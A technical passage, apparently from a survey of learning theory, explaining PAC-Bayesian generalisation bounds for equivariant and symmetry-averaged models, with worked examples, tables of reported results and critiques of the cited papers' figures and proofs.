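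The experiment does not isolate the symmetrisation gap, because none of the networks is the averaged version of another. The data processing inequality covers any fixed map, including PointNet's maximum, but the networks also differ in size. The partly invariant network passes eight times as many features to its next layer as PointNet does, so it has many more weights, and the fully connected network is also much larger than PointNet. Some of the fall in divergence may therefore come from having fewer weights. Lotfi and colleagues avoided this problem in their rotated-digit experiment by matching the number of parameters.

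### Weighting the average by the data

Lyle and colleagues give every transformation equal weight when they average the predictor. Beck and Ochs weight each transformation by how often it occurs in the data, so they do not need a compact group or evenly spread data.

They choose one representative x₀ from each orbit, such as the upright version of a photograph. Every input x is then the result of applying some transformation gₓ to its representative, and the data distribution determines how likely each transformation is within that orbit. The new averaging operator is

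A(f)(x) = gₓ · E[ g⁻¹ · f(g·x₀) ]

where g is a random transformation drawn from the data's distribution for that orbit. The inverse g⁻¹ turns each output back before the averaging, and gₓ turns the result to match x. For an invariant task the outputs need no turning, and A(f)(x) is simply the average output of f over data from the same orbit as x.

Suppose 90% of the photographs of a filled cup show it upright, 10% show it tilted and none show it upside down. A classifier gives "cup" a probability of 0.9 when the cup is upright and 0.7 when it is tilted. The average, weighted by how often each angle occurs in the photographs, is 0.88, and the averaged classifier gives this probability at every angle, even upside down. Equal weights would include the classifier's outputs at angles that never occur in the data.

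This definition also works for translations, because the positions of objects in a collection of photographs always have some distribution, even though that distribution cannot be uniform over the whole plane.

The main theorem assumes that transforming an input transforms its label correspondingly. The loss must be convex in the prediction and must not change when the same transformation acts on both prediction and label. The theorem then has two main parts. One compares the true risks before and after averaging:

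R(Q°) ≤ R(Q)

The other is McAllester's bound with P° and Q° in place of P and Q, for a loss between 0 and 1.

To prove the risk comparison, Beck and Ochs split the true risk into contributions from each orbit. By Jensen's inequality, the loss of the average prediction within an orbit is at most the average of the losses. Because the weights come from the data, that average equals the orbit's contribution to the original predictor's true risk. With equal weights and unevenly distributed data, the two would differ and this step would fail.

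According to the theorem, an equivariant predictor also has the same true risk on orbit representatives as on the original data. Its loss on a rotated image equals its loss on the upright one, so including rotated copies in its training set adds no new information.

Beck and Ochs describe the combined result as a tighter bound. The theorem guarantees that averaging does not increase the margin, but the risk comparison is for true risk, not the training error r(Q°). On a particular sample, averaging can raise the training error by more than it lowers the margin, which increases the bound.

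### Classification error can rise

The claim that averaging cannot increase the true risk needs a convex loss, so it does not carry over to the 0-1 loss that Beck and Ochs report for their classification experiments. The bound on R(Q°) remains valid for this loss because McAllester's theorem does not require convexity.

Averaging can make a classifier much worse, as in this numerical version of a counterexample from Lyle and colleagues. A classifier scores photographs of cats and dogs and answers "cat" if the score is above 0.5. It gives every cat a score of 0.51 at 97% of angles and 0 at the other 3%. It gives every dog 0.49 at 97% of angles and 1 at the other 3%. Its error rate is 3%. Averaged over all angles, the scores are 0.495 for cats and 0.505 for dogs, so the averaged classifier is wrong about every photograph at every angle.

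Averaging votes instead of scores can at most double the error rate, because a majority vote over an orbit can be wrong only if the original classifier was wrong on at least half of that orbit.

Real networks may rarely behave this badly, but the type of loss matters in practice. When Lyle and colleagues tested networks on rotated images of clothing, averaging the outputs at test time consistently lowered the cross-entropy loss, which is convex. It did little harm to accuracy but did not improve it comparably. Training with an exact average over four rotations also lowered the training loss but increased overfitting.

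### The learner does not know the weights

The data-weighted average depends on how often each transformation occurs within each orbit. To calculate it, a learner would have to know the data distribution, but it typically has only one or a few examples from any orbit. The averaged prior is still valid, but nobody can compute it, as with the distribution-dependent priors that Alquier describes.

An equivariant architecture avoids the problem because every function it can represent is already equivariant. Averaging leaves these functions unchanged whatever the weights are, so one can place the prior on them directly. Beck and Ochs state this case as a corollary. Their theorem extends the comparison between a predictor and its averaged version to non-compact groups and uneven data, but McAllester's bound already applied to equivariant networks, including convolutional ones, and never required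 a compact group.

The theorem also assumes that the group acts freely, meaning that no transformation except the identity leaves any input unchanged. Without this assumption, more than one transformation could take the representative to the same input. A picture of a plain disc violates the assumption because every rotation about its centre leaves it unchanged. The two-weight example also violates it, since swapping two equal inputs changes nothing, but averaging still works there. Beck and Ochs adopt the assumption for simplicity, and it seems a minor restriction when symmetric inputs have zero probability.

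In practice, the translations of an image file do not form a group in the sense that the theorem requires, because a long shift pushes the object off the finite grid of pixels and no opposite shift can bring it back. Rotating an image by an arbitrary angle also requires interpolating between pixels, so rotating it back does not restore the original exactly.

### The measured reductions

Beck and Ochs compared equivariant models with non-equivariant baselines on six datasets. For the compact groups, they used an uneven distribution of transformations, such as a limited range of angles, so that the older theorems would not apply. The table gives the equivariant models' results and the reductions relative to the baselines. In top tagging, a particle physics task, a classifier separates jets of particles produced by top quarks from other jets. Its group consists of Lorentz transformations, which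 relate the measurements of observers moving at different speeds.

| Data | Group | KL | KL reduction | Bound | Bound reduction | Test risk | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy example | Plane rotations | 31.5 | 14.5% | 0.463 | 30.6% | 0.383 | 34.8% |
| MNIST | Plane rotations | 7,804.3 | 23.3% | 0.505 | 10.5% | 0.219 | 5.3% |
| MNIST | Plane rotations and translations | 7,410.3 | 18.3% | 0.537 | 10.6% | 0.248 | 15.0% |
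| CIFAR-10 | Plane rotations | 3,303.8 | 37.7% | 0.958 | 10.4% | 0.723 | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Plane rotations and translations | 8,923.1 | 26.4% | 1.332 | 22.6% | 0.945 | 1.5% |
| ModelNet | Rotations in space | 25.2 | 89.2% | 0.938 | 10.9% | 0.868 | 2.0% |
| ModelNet | Scalings | 137.1 | 12.5% | 0.525 | 34.2% | 0.424 | 41.5% |
| Top tagging | Lorentz transformations | 3,320.8 | 49.8% | 0.591 | 12.5% | 0.419 | 3.8% |

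The equivariant model has a lower divergence, bound and test risk in every row. However, only the toy example makes the comparison that the theorem covers, between a posterior and its projection onto symmetric predictors. The other rows compare two different architectures, each with its own prior and posterior over weights. The data processing inequality does not imply that the equivariant architecture will have the lower divergence, so their results are evidence about the architectures and do not test the theorem.

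The comparison on rotated digits is fairly even. Both networks have two convolutional blocks followed by two fully connected layers, and Beck and Ochs describe their parameter counts as comparable. The equivariant network is exactly equivariant only for rotations by multiples of 45 degrees and approximately equivariant for other angles.

Some improvements in the bound come from better predictions rather than a lower divergence. The printed reductions imply that for ModelNet with scalings, the bound fell by about 0.27 and the test risk by about 0.30, so better predictions account for all of the gain. For MNIST with rotations, the bound fell by about 0.06 and the test risk by 0.01, so most of the gain comes from a smaller gap between the two.

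Three of the bounds are higher than the error rate of random guessing. The CIFAR-100 bound of 1.332 is vacuous. The CIFAR-10 bound is 95.8%, while guessing among ten classes gives 90%. The top-tagging bound is 59.1%, while a coin toss gives 50%. The two MNIST bounds and the ModelNet bound for scalings are informative, but far above the best bounds obtained for upright digits with priors trained on part of the data.

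The figures are also inconsistent. The text gives a 58% reduction in divergence for CIFAR-10, but the table gives 37.7%. The text also says that the bounds use the test set, which does not fit the printed numbers. With CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, a test risk of 0.723, a divergence of 3,303.8 and δ = 0.05, McAllester's form would give 1.13 instead of the printed 0.958. The printed bound would fit a sample of about 30,000 images with the same error rate.

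If the images used to compute the bound had played no part in training, the trained posterior could also be used as the prior. The divergence would then be zero, leaving nothing for the symmetrisation gap to reduce, and the margin for 10,000 images would be only 2.7 percentage points.

The table lists the toy example's group as rotations, but the appendix describes multiplication by positive numbers. The target depends only on the ratio x₁/x₂, which these scalings leave unchanged. The predictors also include the terms sin(x₁) and sin(x₂), which do change. Beck and Ochs state that averaging removes these terms because positive and negative values cancel, but positive scalings never move a point to the opposite side of the origin. In the toy data, the distance from the origin has an exponential distribution with mean 5, so the average of sin(x₁) along the ray through (0.6, 0.8) is 0.3 rather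 than zero. Adding negative scalings to the group would fix the argument, since they also preserve the ratio.

That repair would not justify the toy example's bound, because the theorem requires a loss between 0 and 1 and the example uses squared error, which has no upper limit here.

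## How is a bound derived for a network built to be equivariant layer by layer?

Equivariant layers make a network symmetric without averaging and reduce its number of free parameters. One can derive a bound directly from those parameters.

*A PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bound for Equivariant Networks* (Behboodi, Cesa and Cohen, 2022) derives a bound for networks in which each layer is equivariant to a compact group. It adapts the method used for ordinary networks in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017). Beck and Ochs point out that the resulting bound applies to a single trained network, not to a posterior over networks.

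### Irreducible representations as frequencies

On a circle, frequencies show what an equivariant layer can do. Let f(θ) be the brightness of an image at angle θ on a ring. We can write it as a sum of waves:

f(θ) = Σ aₙ exp(inθ)

Rotating the ring by θ₀ multiplies aₙ by exp(−inθ₀). Suppose a linear layer passes frequency n of its input to frequency k of its output with weight Wₖₙ. Rotating the input multiplies this contribution by exp(−inθ₀), while rotating the output multiplies it by exp(−ikθ₀). In an equivariant layer the two results must agree for every angle, so Wₖₙ is zero unless k = n. The layer can therefore only rescale the amplitude of each frequency and shift its phase.

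Other compact groups have irreducible representations, or irreps, in place of frequencies. A representation assigns a matrix to each transformation, so that composing two transformations corresponds to multiplying their matrices. It is irreducible if no change of coordinates splits it into smaller independent blocks. By Maschke's theorem, which extends from finite to compact groups, every finite-dimensional representation splits into irreps. One can therefore describe the values in any layer by listing the irreps they contain and the number of copies of each.

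### Schur's lemma and the free parameters

By Schur's lemma, an equivariant linear map between two different irreps must be zero, and one from an irrep to itself can only multiply by a single complex number. Neural networks use real numbers, and an equivariant linear map from a real irrep to itself has 1, 2 or 4 free parameters.

The circle illustrates the first two cases. Frequency 0 is a single number, the average brightness, and a layer can only rescale it, which takes one parameter. Every higher frequency has a cosine part and a sine part, and rotating the ring rotates this pair of numbers as a vector in the plane. The only 2 × 2 matrices that commute with all these rotations have the rows (a, −b) and (b, a), so there are two free parameters instead of four. If the group also contains reflections, b must be zero, which leaves one. The case with four parameters needs an irrep of at least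 four dimensions, and none of the groups in the experiments below has one.

A block of this kind stretches every vector by the same factor, which is √(a² + b²) in the example. The spectral norm of a matrix W, written ‖W‖, is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. The squared spectral norm of a single block is therefore the sum of the squares of its free parameters, which makes the block easy to handle in the proof.

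The cyclic group C₄ contains the rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. A signal on this group has one value for each angle, x₀ to x₃, and a quarter turn moves each value on by one place. It splits into three irreps:

| Part of the signal | Effect of a quarter turn | Dimension | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ + x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | None | 1 | 1 |
| x₀ − x₁ + x₂ − x₃ | Reverses the sign | 1 | 1 |
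| (x₀ − x₂, x₁ − x₃) | Rotates the pair by 90 degrees | 2 | 2 |

An unrestricted linear map from four values to four values has 16 parameters, while an equivariant one has 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. The equivariant map is a group convolution, which applies one filter of four values at each of the four angles. In practice, layers have many channels, each with its own signal, so they contain many copies of each irrep. If one layer has m copies of an irrep and the next has m′, the connection between them has m × m′ × c parameters for that irrep, where c is 1, 2 or 4.

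### Adding noise to the free parameters

The proof needs a posterior, even though the final bound is for one network. Behboodi and colleagues add independent Gaussian noise with variance σ² to each free parameter of the trained network. Because the noise affects only the free parameters, every network drawn from this posterior is also equivariant. The prior has the same variance but is centred at zero, so the divergence is

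KL(Q||P) = ‖w‖² / (2σ²)

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squares of all the free parameters. More noise makes the divergence smaller but changes the network's outputs more. The rest of the proof finds a noise level that cannot change them too much.

Let Wₗ be the matrix of layer l and Uₗ the noise in that matrix. Neyshabur and colleagues proved that for a network with L layers and inputs no longer than B, the change in the output is at most

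e · B · (‖W₁‖ × … × ‖W_L‖) · Σ ‖Uₗ‖/‖Wₗ‖

Noise in one layer changes that layer's output by at most ‖Uₗ‖ times the length of its input, and later layers can stretch the change. The proof requires ‖Uₗ‖ to be at most ‖Wₗ‖/L, so noise multiplies each layer's stretching factor by at most 1 + 1/L. Over L layers, these increases multiply the total stretching by less than e, about 2.72. For three layers with norm 2, noise of norm 0.02 in each and inputs of length 1, the output changes by at most 2.72 × 8 × 0.03, or about 0.65, where 8 is the product of the layer norms and 0.03 is the sum of the ratios ‖Uₗ‖/‖Wₗ‖.

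Behboodi and colleagues state this result without the condition on the size of the noise, but it is false for large noise. Their theorem still holds because the noise level they choose satisfies the condition whenever the bound is informative.

### How large is the noise in a layer?

The perturbation bound depends on ‖Uₗ‖, which is random. For one irrep, the squares of the noise values add up to σ² times a chi-squared variable, a standard distribution that rarely goes far above its mean. Behboodi and colleagues combine the blocks and allow for all irreps and layers at once. With probability at least one half, every layer satisfies

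‖Uₗ‖ ≤ σ√Mₗ, where Mₗ = 5 ln(2K) · max(m × m′ × c)

Here K is the total number of copies of irreps in the network's layers. The maximum is over the irreps in layer l, and the quantity inside it is the number of free parameters the layer has for one irrep.

### From a noisy network to the trained one

The next step uses the scores that the network gives each class. The network predicts the class with the highest score. Its score margin on an example is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. The margin loss at level γ counts an example as an error if its score margin is at most γ. The score margin is unrelated to the margin that a bound adds to the training error, which this section calls the complexity term.

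Suppose γ = 10 and the noise changes every score by at most γ/4, or 2.5. The difference between two scores then changes by at most 5. If the trained network misclassifies an image, every such noisy network has a score margin of at most 5 on it. If a noisy network has a score margin of at most 5 on a training image, the trained network's is at most 10. This gives a chain of inequalities:

true risk of the trained network

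≤ true margin loss of the noisy networks at level 5

≤ their empirical margin loss at level 5 + complexity term

≤ empirical margin loss of the trained network at level 10 + complexity term

The middle step is an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound. The other steps are simple comparisons of scores that extend the guarantee from a stochastic predictor to a single network.

The noise is guaranteed to stay within the γ/4 limit only with probability at least one half. PAC-Bayes bounds hold for every posterior, so the proof can discard the noisy networks that exceed the limit and use the distribution over the rest. Neyshabur and colleagues show that this raises the divergence to at most 2(KL + 1). Behboodi and colleagues' version of this step omits the small constant because of a sign error, but this makes no practical difference.

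The argument is conservative because the γ/4 limit must hold for every input of length up to B, including inputs unlike the data. Dziugaite and Roy's bounds for stochastic networks need only the average effect of the noise on the training images.

### A finite set of priors

The permitted noise level depends on the spectral norms of the trained weights. Because the prior uses the same noise level, the prior would depend on the training data, and the theorem only holds for priors that don't.

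The solution starts by rescaling the layers of the ReLU network, which need not change its function, so that every layer has the same spectral norm, β. The noise level that meets the γ/4 limit is then

σ = γ / (4eB · β^(L−1) · Σ√Mₗ)

Only β depends on the training data, and only a limited range of its values matters. If β^L is below γ/(2B), the scores are too small for any example to reach a score margin of γ, so the empirical margin loss is 100%. If β^L is above γ√n/(2B), where n is the number of training examples, the complexity term exceeds 1. Between these limits, a grid of about L · n^(1/(2L)) values contains one close enough to any β. The proof fixes one prior for each grid value and combines them with a union bound. For three layers and 1,024 examples, this takes about ten priors, which adds only ln 10, or 2.3, to the divergence.

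### The theorem

Putting the noise level into the divergence gives Behboodi and colleagues' Theorem 4.1. With high probability, the true risk of an equivariant network is at most its empirical margin loss plus a complexity term of order

√[ (‖W₁‖² × … × ‖W_L‖²) · (Σ√Mₗ)² · Σ(‖wₗ‖²/‖Wₗ‖²) / (γ²n) ]

where ‖wₗ‖² is the sum of the squares of the free parameters in layer l. This expression leaves out constant factors, the length of the inputs and a smaller logarithmic term.

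The first factor is an upper limit on how much the whole network can stretch its input. The second depends only on the architecture. It is smaller for a layer that uses many different irreps than for one of the same width that repeats a few, and Behboodi and colleagues suggest using this to guide design. The third factor is small if each layer concentrates its effect in a few directions.

In a group convolutional network, the layers consist of channels with one value for each element of the group H. If layer l has kₗ channels, the architecture factor becomes, apart from a constant,

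Q_H = (Σ√(kₗ₋₁kₗ))² · D_H · ln(2E_H Σkₗ)

Each irrep has a dimension d and a number of free parameters c. D_H is the largest value of d²/c among the irreps, and E_H is the sum of d/c over them. For C₄, the values of d²/c are 1, 1 and 4/2, so D_H = 2. The values of d/c are 1, 1 and 2/2, so E_H = 3. D_H is at most 2 for groups of planar rotations, and at most 4 if the group includes reflections.

### How the bound changes with the size of the group

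People who compare groups usually keep the width of each layer fixed, so a layer with 2,048 values has 2,048 channels without symmetry, 512 with C₄ and 128 with C₁₆, the group of 16 rotations. The table shows the effect on a layer that maps 2,048 values to 512. The last column gives √Q_H for this layer alone, because the complexity term is proportional to √Q_H.

| Group | Free parameters | D_H | E_H | √Q_H |
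|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048,576 | 1 | 1 | 2,990 |
| C₄ | 262,144 | 2 | 3 | 1,040 |
| C₁₆ | 65,536 | 2 | 9 | 255 |

Going from C₄ to C₁₆ makes the group four times larger and √Q_H about four times smaller, because of the explicit factor of 1/|H|, where |H| is the number of elements in the group. Going from no symmetry to C₄ reduces √Q_H by less because D_H doubles.

In the experiments, however, the whole bound fell only as about 1/√|H|. Behboodi and colleagues attribute the difference to the third factor of the theorem, which grew roughly in proportion to |H|. This factor is under a square root, so its growth changes a decrease of 1/|H| into one of 1/√|H|. The factor may grow because an equivariant layer that responds strongly to one pattern must respond equally strongly to every rotated copy of it, which spreads the layer's effect over more directions. For example, a filter that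 copies its input unchanged has a spectral norm of 1 for any group, but the squares of its free parameters add up to 1 with no symmetry, 3 with C₄ and 9 with C₁₆.

### The contrast with the bound for ordinary networks

An equivariant network is also an ordinary network whose weight matrices happen to have repeated entries, so Neyshabur and colleagues' original bound applies to it. For layers of width h, its complexity term is of order

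√[ L²h ln(Lh) · (‖W₁‖² × … × ‖W_L‖²) · Σ(‖Wₗ‖_F²/‖Wₗ‖²) / (γ²n) ]

where the squared Frobenius norm ‖Wₗ‖_F² is the sum of the squares of all the entries in the matrix. The symmetry affects this bound only through the norms. As the group grows, the ratio of the norms grows too, so Behboodi and colleagues conclude that the bound gets worse by about √|H|, although larger groups usually generalise better.

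Neyshabur and colleagues noted that their bound was much looser than Dziugaite and Roy's numerical bounds, and strictly worse than one that Peter Bartlett and two co-authors had since proved. They also showed that, even under favourable assumptions, their bound improves on one based on the VC dimension only if the weight matrices have some special structure, such as many similar units.

Behboodi and colleagues derived an alternative bound that keeps the noise on the irreps' free parameters but estimates ‖Uₗ‖ with a general theorem on random matrices, as Neyshabur and colleagues had done. Its explicit factor is 1/√|H| instead of 1/|H|. Once the norm ratios grow, the bound barely depends on the group.

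The main theorem's bound improves faster than the alternative's as the group grows, but this comes from a looser estimate of the noise and is not evidence that it is the better of the two. For the C₄ layer in the table, in a three-layer network, the main theorem limits the spectral norm of the noise to about 2,300σ, while the alternative limits it to about 144σ. A standard approximation for random matrices puts the typical value near 48σ. The main proof allows for the noise in all the copies of an irrep to push in the same direction, which independent noise almost never does. This overstates the noise by a factor that grows as the square root of the number of channels. At fixed width, a larger group has fewer channels, so the overstatement shrinks and the bound improves.

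Adding noise directly to the filter values appears to give the same factor of 1/√|H| as the alternative bound, although Behboodi and colleagues state that it leads back to the original bound for ordinary networks. Each filter value occurs |H| times in the weight matrix but only once in the divergence, so the sum of squares in the divergence is |H| times smaller than the squared Frobenius norm. For cyclic groups, noise on the filter values is nearly identical to noise on the frequencies, because independent noise of equal variance on the filter values becomes independent noise on the frequencies, with variances that differ by at most a factor of two. The saving therefore comes from sharing weights and does not depend on whether they are described by filter values or frequencies.

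### What the experiments found

Behboodi and colleagues tested the bound on synthetic data, rotated MNIST digits and transformed CIFAR-10 images. The groups were C_N, which contains N rotations, and D_N, which contains N rotations and N reflections. In the first synthetic dataset, each input was a set of points on six circles, which together form a torus. A rotation turned all the circles at once, some faster than others. The fastest turned between one and six times per full rotation, depending on the version of the data. Each of 32 starting points got a random label, and its rotated copies kept that label. A second synthetic dataset added reflections.

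The networks had three or four linear layers and were trained without weight decay or other regularisation. Training continued until the network classified 99% of the training set correctly with a score margin above γ, which was 10 for the synthetic data and 2 for the images. The empirical margin loss was therefore about 1% in every case, so the bounds differed almost entirely because of the complexity term.

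With training set size fixed, networks with larger groups generally had smaller generalisation gaps and smaller bounds. On the synthetic data, the bound from the main theorem increased roughly in line with the measured gap, while the alternative bound did not reflect the effect of the group. When the data contained only low frequencies, the gap stopped shrinking once the group was moderately large, and the bound also levelled off.

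The results on images supported the theorem less strongly, because the bound rose faster than linearly with the gap and the alternative bound did no worse.

When Behboodi and colleagues trained the same networks on random labels, the bound was always higher than for the true labels, as it should be. However, the bounds were generally vacuous, and the main theorem's bounds were larger than those from the alternative.

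The bounds also grew with the size of the training set, although more data should make a bound tighter. Nagarajan and Kolter had already found this problem in other bounds based on spectral norms. Behboodi and colleagues therefore use their bound only to compare groups at a fixed sample size, not to predict test error.

### What the bound adds to a count of parameters

Behboodi and colleagues also plotted the gap against 1/√|H| alone, which can be computed without training the network or calculating any norms. The two were strongly correlated on both the synthetic data and the images.

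These experiments fixed the network widths, so a network with a group of 16 elements had one sixteenth as many free parameters as one with no symmetry. A classical bound that grows as the square root of the number of parameters would also fall as 1/√|H|. The correlation therefore cannot separate the effect of symmetry from the effect of having fewer parameters. Lotfi and colleagues' experiment with rotated digits did separate them, because it compared networks with the same number of parameters.

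However, the size of the group does not fully explain generalisation. C₂ₙ and D_N both have 2N elements, but only D_N includes reflections. On synthetic data with reflections and low frequencies, extra rotations eventually stop helping, while reflections let the network generalise to a new set of inputs. The correlation with 1/√|H| was weaker on this data. The bound's architecture factor, √Q_H, does not correct this, because D_H is usually 4 for D_N and 2 for C₂ₙ, which makes √Q_H about 1.4 times larger for D_N, the group that suits the data better.

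The bound is useful because it depends on the norms of the trained weights. These norms differ between a network that learned real labels and one that learned random labels, so the bound differs too, even though the group size and the number of parameters are the same. Neyshabur and colleagues' bound for ordinary networks depends on similar norms, so this advantage does not come from the treatment of symmetry.

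Two of the three authors returned to the subject with a different technique. Behboodi and Cesa (2024), in *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks*, used Rademacher complexity to study group convolutional networks with one hidden layer. Their complexity term is of order

B · M₁ · M₂ / √n

where M₁ and M₂ limit the norms of the output weights and the filters. It does not depend on the width, the number of channels or the size of the group, except through those norms. They also proved a matching lower limit on the Rademacher complexity, so this analysis cannot do much better for such networks in the worst case.

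Working with frequencies did not help this analysis, although it had helped the earlier proof. Equivariance was not essential either, because Behboodi and Cesa show that other ways of sharing the same number of weights give an equally good bound if the sharing patterns satisfy an orthogonality condition. Neither of their papers assumes that the data are symmetric. The complexity term is the same whether or not they are, and a mistaken symmetry can affect the bound only through the training error.

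In Behboodi and Cesa's experiments, M₁M₂/√n rose with the generalisation gap across groups and fell as the training set grew, so the shallow networks avoided the problem of the 2022 bound. The effect of group size was less clear than before. They report that larger groups had smaller gaps, but that the gap seemed to be lowest for medium-sized groups, and they leave the question open.

For a network with L hidden layers, Behboodi and Cesa's bound contains the factor |H|^((L−1)/2), where |H| is the size of the group. This factor is 16 for three hidden layers and a group of 16 elements. With more than one hidden layer and the norms held fixed, the bound gets worse as the group grows. Other techniques could make the dependence on group size logarithmic, but Behboodi and Cesa consider norm-based bounds of limited use for deep networks in any case.

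### The same method for quantum models

Rodriguez-Grasa, Caro and colleagues (2026) apply the method to quantum circuits that classify data in *A PAC-Bayesian approach to generalization for quantum models*. Each layer of such a circuit is a quantum channel, a map from one quantum state to another. They measure a layer's weights as deviations from the channel that turns every input into the same completely random state. A circuit whose layers are all this channel has learned nothing, so it has the same role as zero weights in the proof above.

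For circuits with a symmetry, Schur's lemma again splits each layer into blocks, one per irrep, and the noise applies only to the free parameters in those blocks. The bound depends on the dimensions of the irreps, the number of copies of each and the norms of the trained blocks. Rodriguez-Grasa and colleagues argue that, for highly symmetric problems, it can be much tighter than their general bound.

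The experiments did not cover the symmetric version. They used two kinds of circuit without the symmetry constraint, trained on only eight quantum states and tested on 1,000. Across 1,400 training runs, the main norm-based part of the bound had a correlation of 0.26 with the generalisation gap for one kind of circuit and 0.46 for the other.

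## What does symmetry gain when it holds, and cost when it does not?

The complexity terms in the last two sections do not depend on whether the data are symmetric, so a wrong symmetry can lower them just as a correct one can. For a given posterior, any harm from a wrong symmetry must appear in the empirical risk.

### A 6 and a 9

Turning a printed 6 by 180 degrees gives a 9, so a classifier that is invariant to half-turns must give both the same label. If all ten digits are equally common, it gets half of the 6s and 9s wrong, which is 10% of all digits.

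In the earlier worked example, with 60,000 images, an empirical risk of 3% and a divergence of 5,000, the Seeger-Maurer bound was 15.4%. Suppose that half-turn invariance raises the empirical risk to 13% but cuts the divergence to 1,000. The bound then rises to 20.0%. The divergence would have to fall below about 130 for the invariant classifier to have the better bound, and that classifier would still make over four times as many errors on the training images.

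When a symmetry does not hold, training can still make the empirical risk low but increase the divergence. In a sample of handwritten digits, no image is an exact half-turn of another, so a flexible network that is invariant to half-turns could memorise every label. Its empirical risk would be low, but its posterior would probably have to move further from the prior to separate the 6s from upside-down 9s.

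### The least error a wrong symmetry can cause

*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proves a general lower bound on this kind of error. An invariant classifier gives the same answer for a whole orbit, so its best choice is the most probable label there. Its lowest possible error rate is the total probability of all the other labels, summed over the orbits, however much training data it has. If 6s are twice as common as 9s, the best answer for both is "6", and the error rate on these two digits is one third.

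For regression with squared error, an invariant predictor does best on an orbit by outputting the target's mean there, weighted by how often each input occurs. Its lowest possible error there is the target's variance around that mean. Beck and Ochs's averaging operator uses the same weights.

Wang and colleagues compared an ordinary convolutional network with one that is invariant to D₄, the group of four rotations and four reflections. The table shows accuracy on some of the digits.

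| Digit | Printed, ordinary | Printed, invariant | Handwritten, ordinary | Handwritten, invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 96.6% | 92.5% | 98.2% | 96.2% |
| 6 | 94.9% | 63.1% | 98.0% | 93.7% |
| 9 | 96.1% | 76.2% | 96.8% | 95.3% |
| 2 | 97.1% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 91.8% |
| 5 | 92.9% | 93.5% | 98.5% | 95.0% |

In theory, the invariant network can reach at most 90% accuracy on printed digits. Wang and colleagues suggest that it did slightly better because a rotated 9 is not quite a 6 in some fonts. Handwritten 6s and 9s are easier to tell apart, but a reflected 2 looks like a 5, so the invariant network also lost accuracy on 2s and 5s.

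Imposing a symmetry can reduce accuracy even if the transformed inputs never occur in the data. Suppose that four points in space belong to two classes, one above the ground and one below it, so that a horizontal plane separates them. A linear classifier that must ignore the difference between above and below can use only the points' positions on a map. If the classes occupy opposite corners of a square on that map, no straight line separates them, and the classifier labels at most three of the four points correctly. The lower bound is zero here because it assumes a model that can represent any invariant function. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found cases in which such a symmetry helps.

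### An exact gain for linear regression

Even when the symmetry holds, the PAC-Bayes results only compare upper bounds on the error, and a model with a smaller bound may not have a smaller error. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, point out that ordinary training on many symmetric datasets might produce nearly invariant predictors anyway. Building in the symmetry would then gain almost nothing.

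They prove that there is a gain in one case, and calculate it exactly. The inputs have d coordinates, drawn from a normal distribution that is the same in every direction. The output is an invariant linear function of the input plus noise with variance σ². Least squares fits a linear predictor to n examples, and averaging over the group then makes it invariant. If n is greater than d + 1, averaging lowers the expected squared error on new data by

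σ² · a / (n − d − 1)

where a is the number of independent directions in the space of weights that averaging removes. If the group contains all orderings of the coordinates, only the mean weight remains, so a = d − 1. If it only reflects one coordinate, a = 1.

With 100 coordinates, 201 examples and a noise variance of 1, errors in the estimated weights add 1.00 to the test error of least squares. Averaging over orderings removes 0.99 of this, while the gain for the reflection is 0.01. The gain becomes infinite when the number of examples is close to the number of coordinates, where least squares is unstable. With fewer examples than that, there is a gain even without noise.

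This theorem follows from an identity that also covers non-linear predictors. If the target is equivariant and all members of each orbit are equally likely, averaging the predictor lowers its expected squared error by exactly the mean square of the part that averaging removes. Beck and Ochs's comparison of true risks is only an inequality, but it also applies to other convex losses and unevenly distributed data.

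Averaging removes the same k − 1 directions in both approaches. In Lyle and colleagues' linear example, these directions drop out of the divergence, which reduces the complexity term in the PAC-Bayes bound. Elesedy and Zaidi instead calculate the reduction in the error itself.

### How much data does it take before a broken symmetry hurts?

Mohammad, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *The Symmetry Budget*, carry out a similar calculation for a symmetry that holds only approximately. The inputs and outputs are signals with d values on a ring. The target is a convolution, which is equivariant to shifts around the ring, plus a departure of size ε that breaks the symmetry. A convolutional layer has d free parameters and an unrestricted linear layer has d². Ignoring smaller terms, their errors above the noise level are

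convolutional layer: ε² + σ²d/n

unrestricted layer: σ²d²/n

The convolutional layer can never remove the error ε², but it has far fewer parameters to estimate. The two errors are equal when

n = σ²d(d − 1)/ε²

The convolutional layer is better below this threshold sample size and worse above it. Halving the departure ε quadruples the threshold. With d = 12 and σ = 0.5, the predicted threshold is 3,300 examples for ε = 0.1 and 206 for ε = 0.4. The measured values were 3,357 and 224. Small two-layer networks behaved similarly. For ε = 0.4, the equivariant network had the lower error with 800 examples (0.024 against 0.032) but the higher error with 3,200 (0.023 against 0.011).

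A compromise is to build in only k of the d shifts. If the departure has no particular structure, the expected error is roughly

ε² · d/(d − 1) · (1 − 1/k) + σ²d²/(kn)

Both terms are linear in 1/k, so the best choice is all the shifts or none, except at the threshold. The next correction does not change this because it is concave in 1/k, although Mohammad and colleagues call it convex.

Building in only part of the symmetry can give the lowest error if the target's departure from the full symmetry has some symmetry of its own. In one experiment, the target was close to equivariant under 4 of the 12 shifts. The full symmetry gave the lowest error up to about 50 examples, the group of 4 shifts from 80 to 2,500, and no symmetry from 5,000 onwards.

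A PAC-Bayes bound has the same trade-off. Imposing a wrong symmetry reduces the complexity term but adds error to the empirical risk. As the sample grows, the complexity term matters less, while the added error remains.

### Counting orbits instead of inputs

An invariant function is fully determined by its values on one representative of each orbit. Sannai, Imaizumi and Kawano (2019), in *Improved Generalization Bounds of Group Invariant / Equivariant Deep Networks*, use the size of this smaller space to bound the generalisation gap. If an input is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1 whose order doesn't matter, the sorted lists can serve as representatives. They fill only 1/d! of the cube of possible inputs. For a group G that permutes the coordinates, their bound is

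√( C / (|G| · n^(2/d)) ) + √( 2 ln(1/δ) / n )

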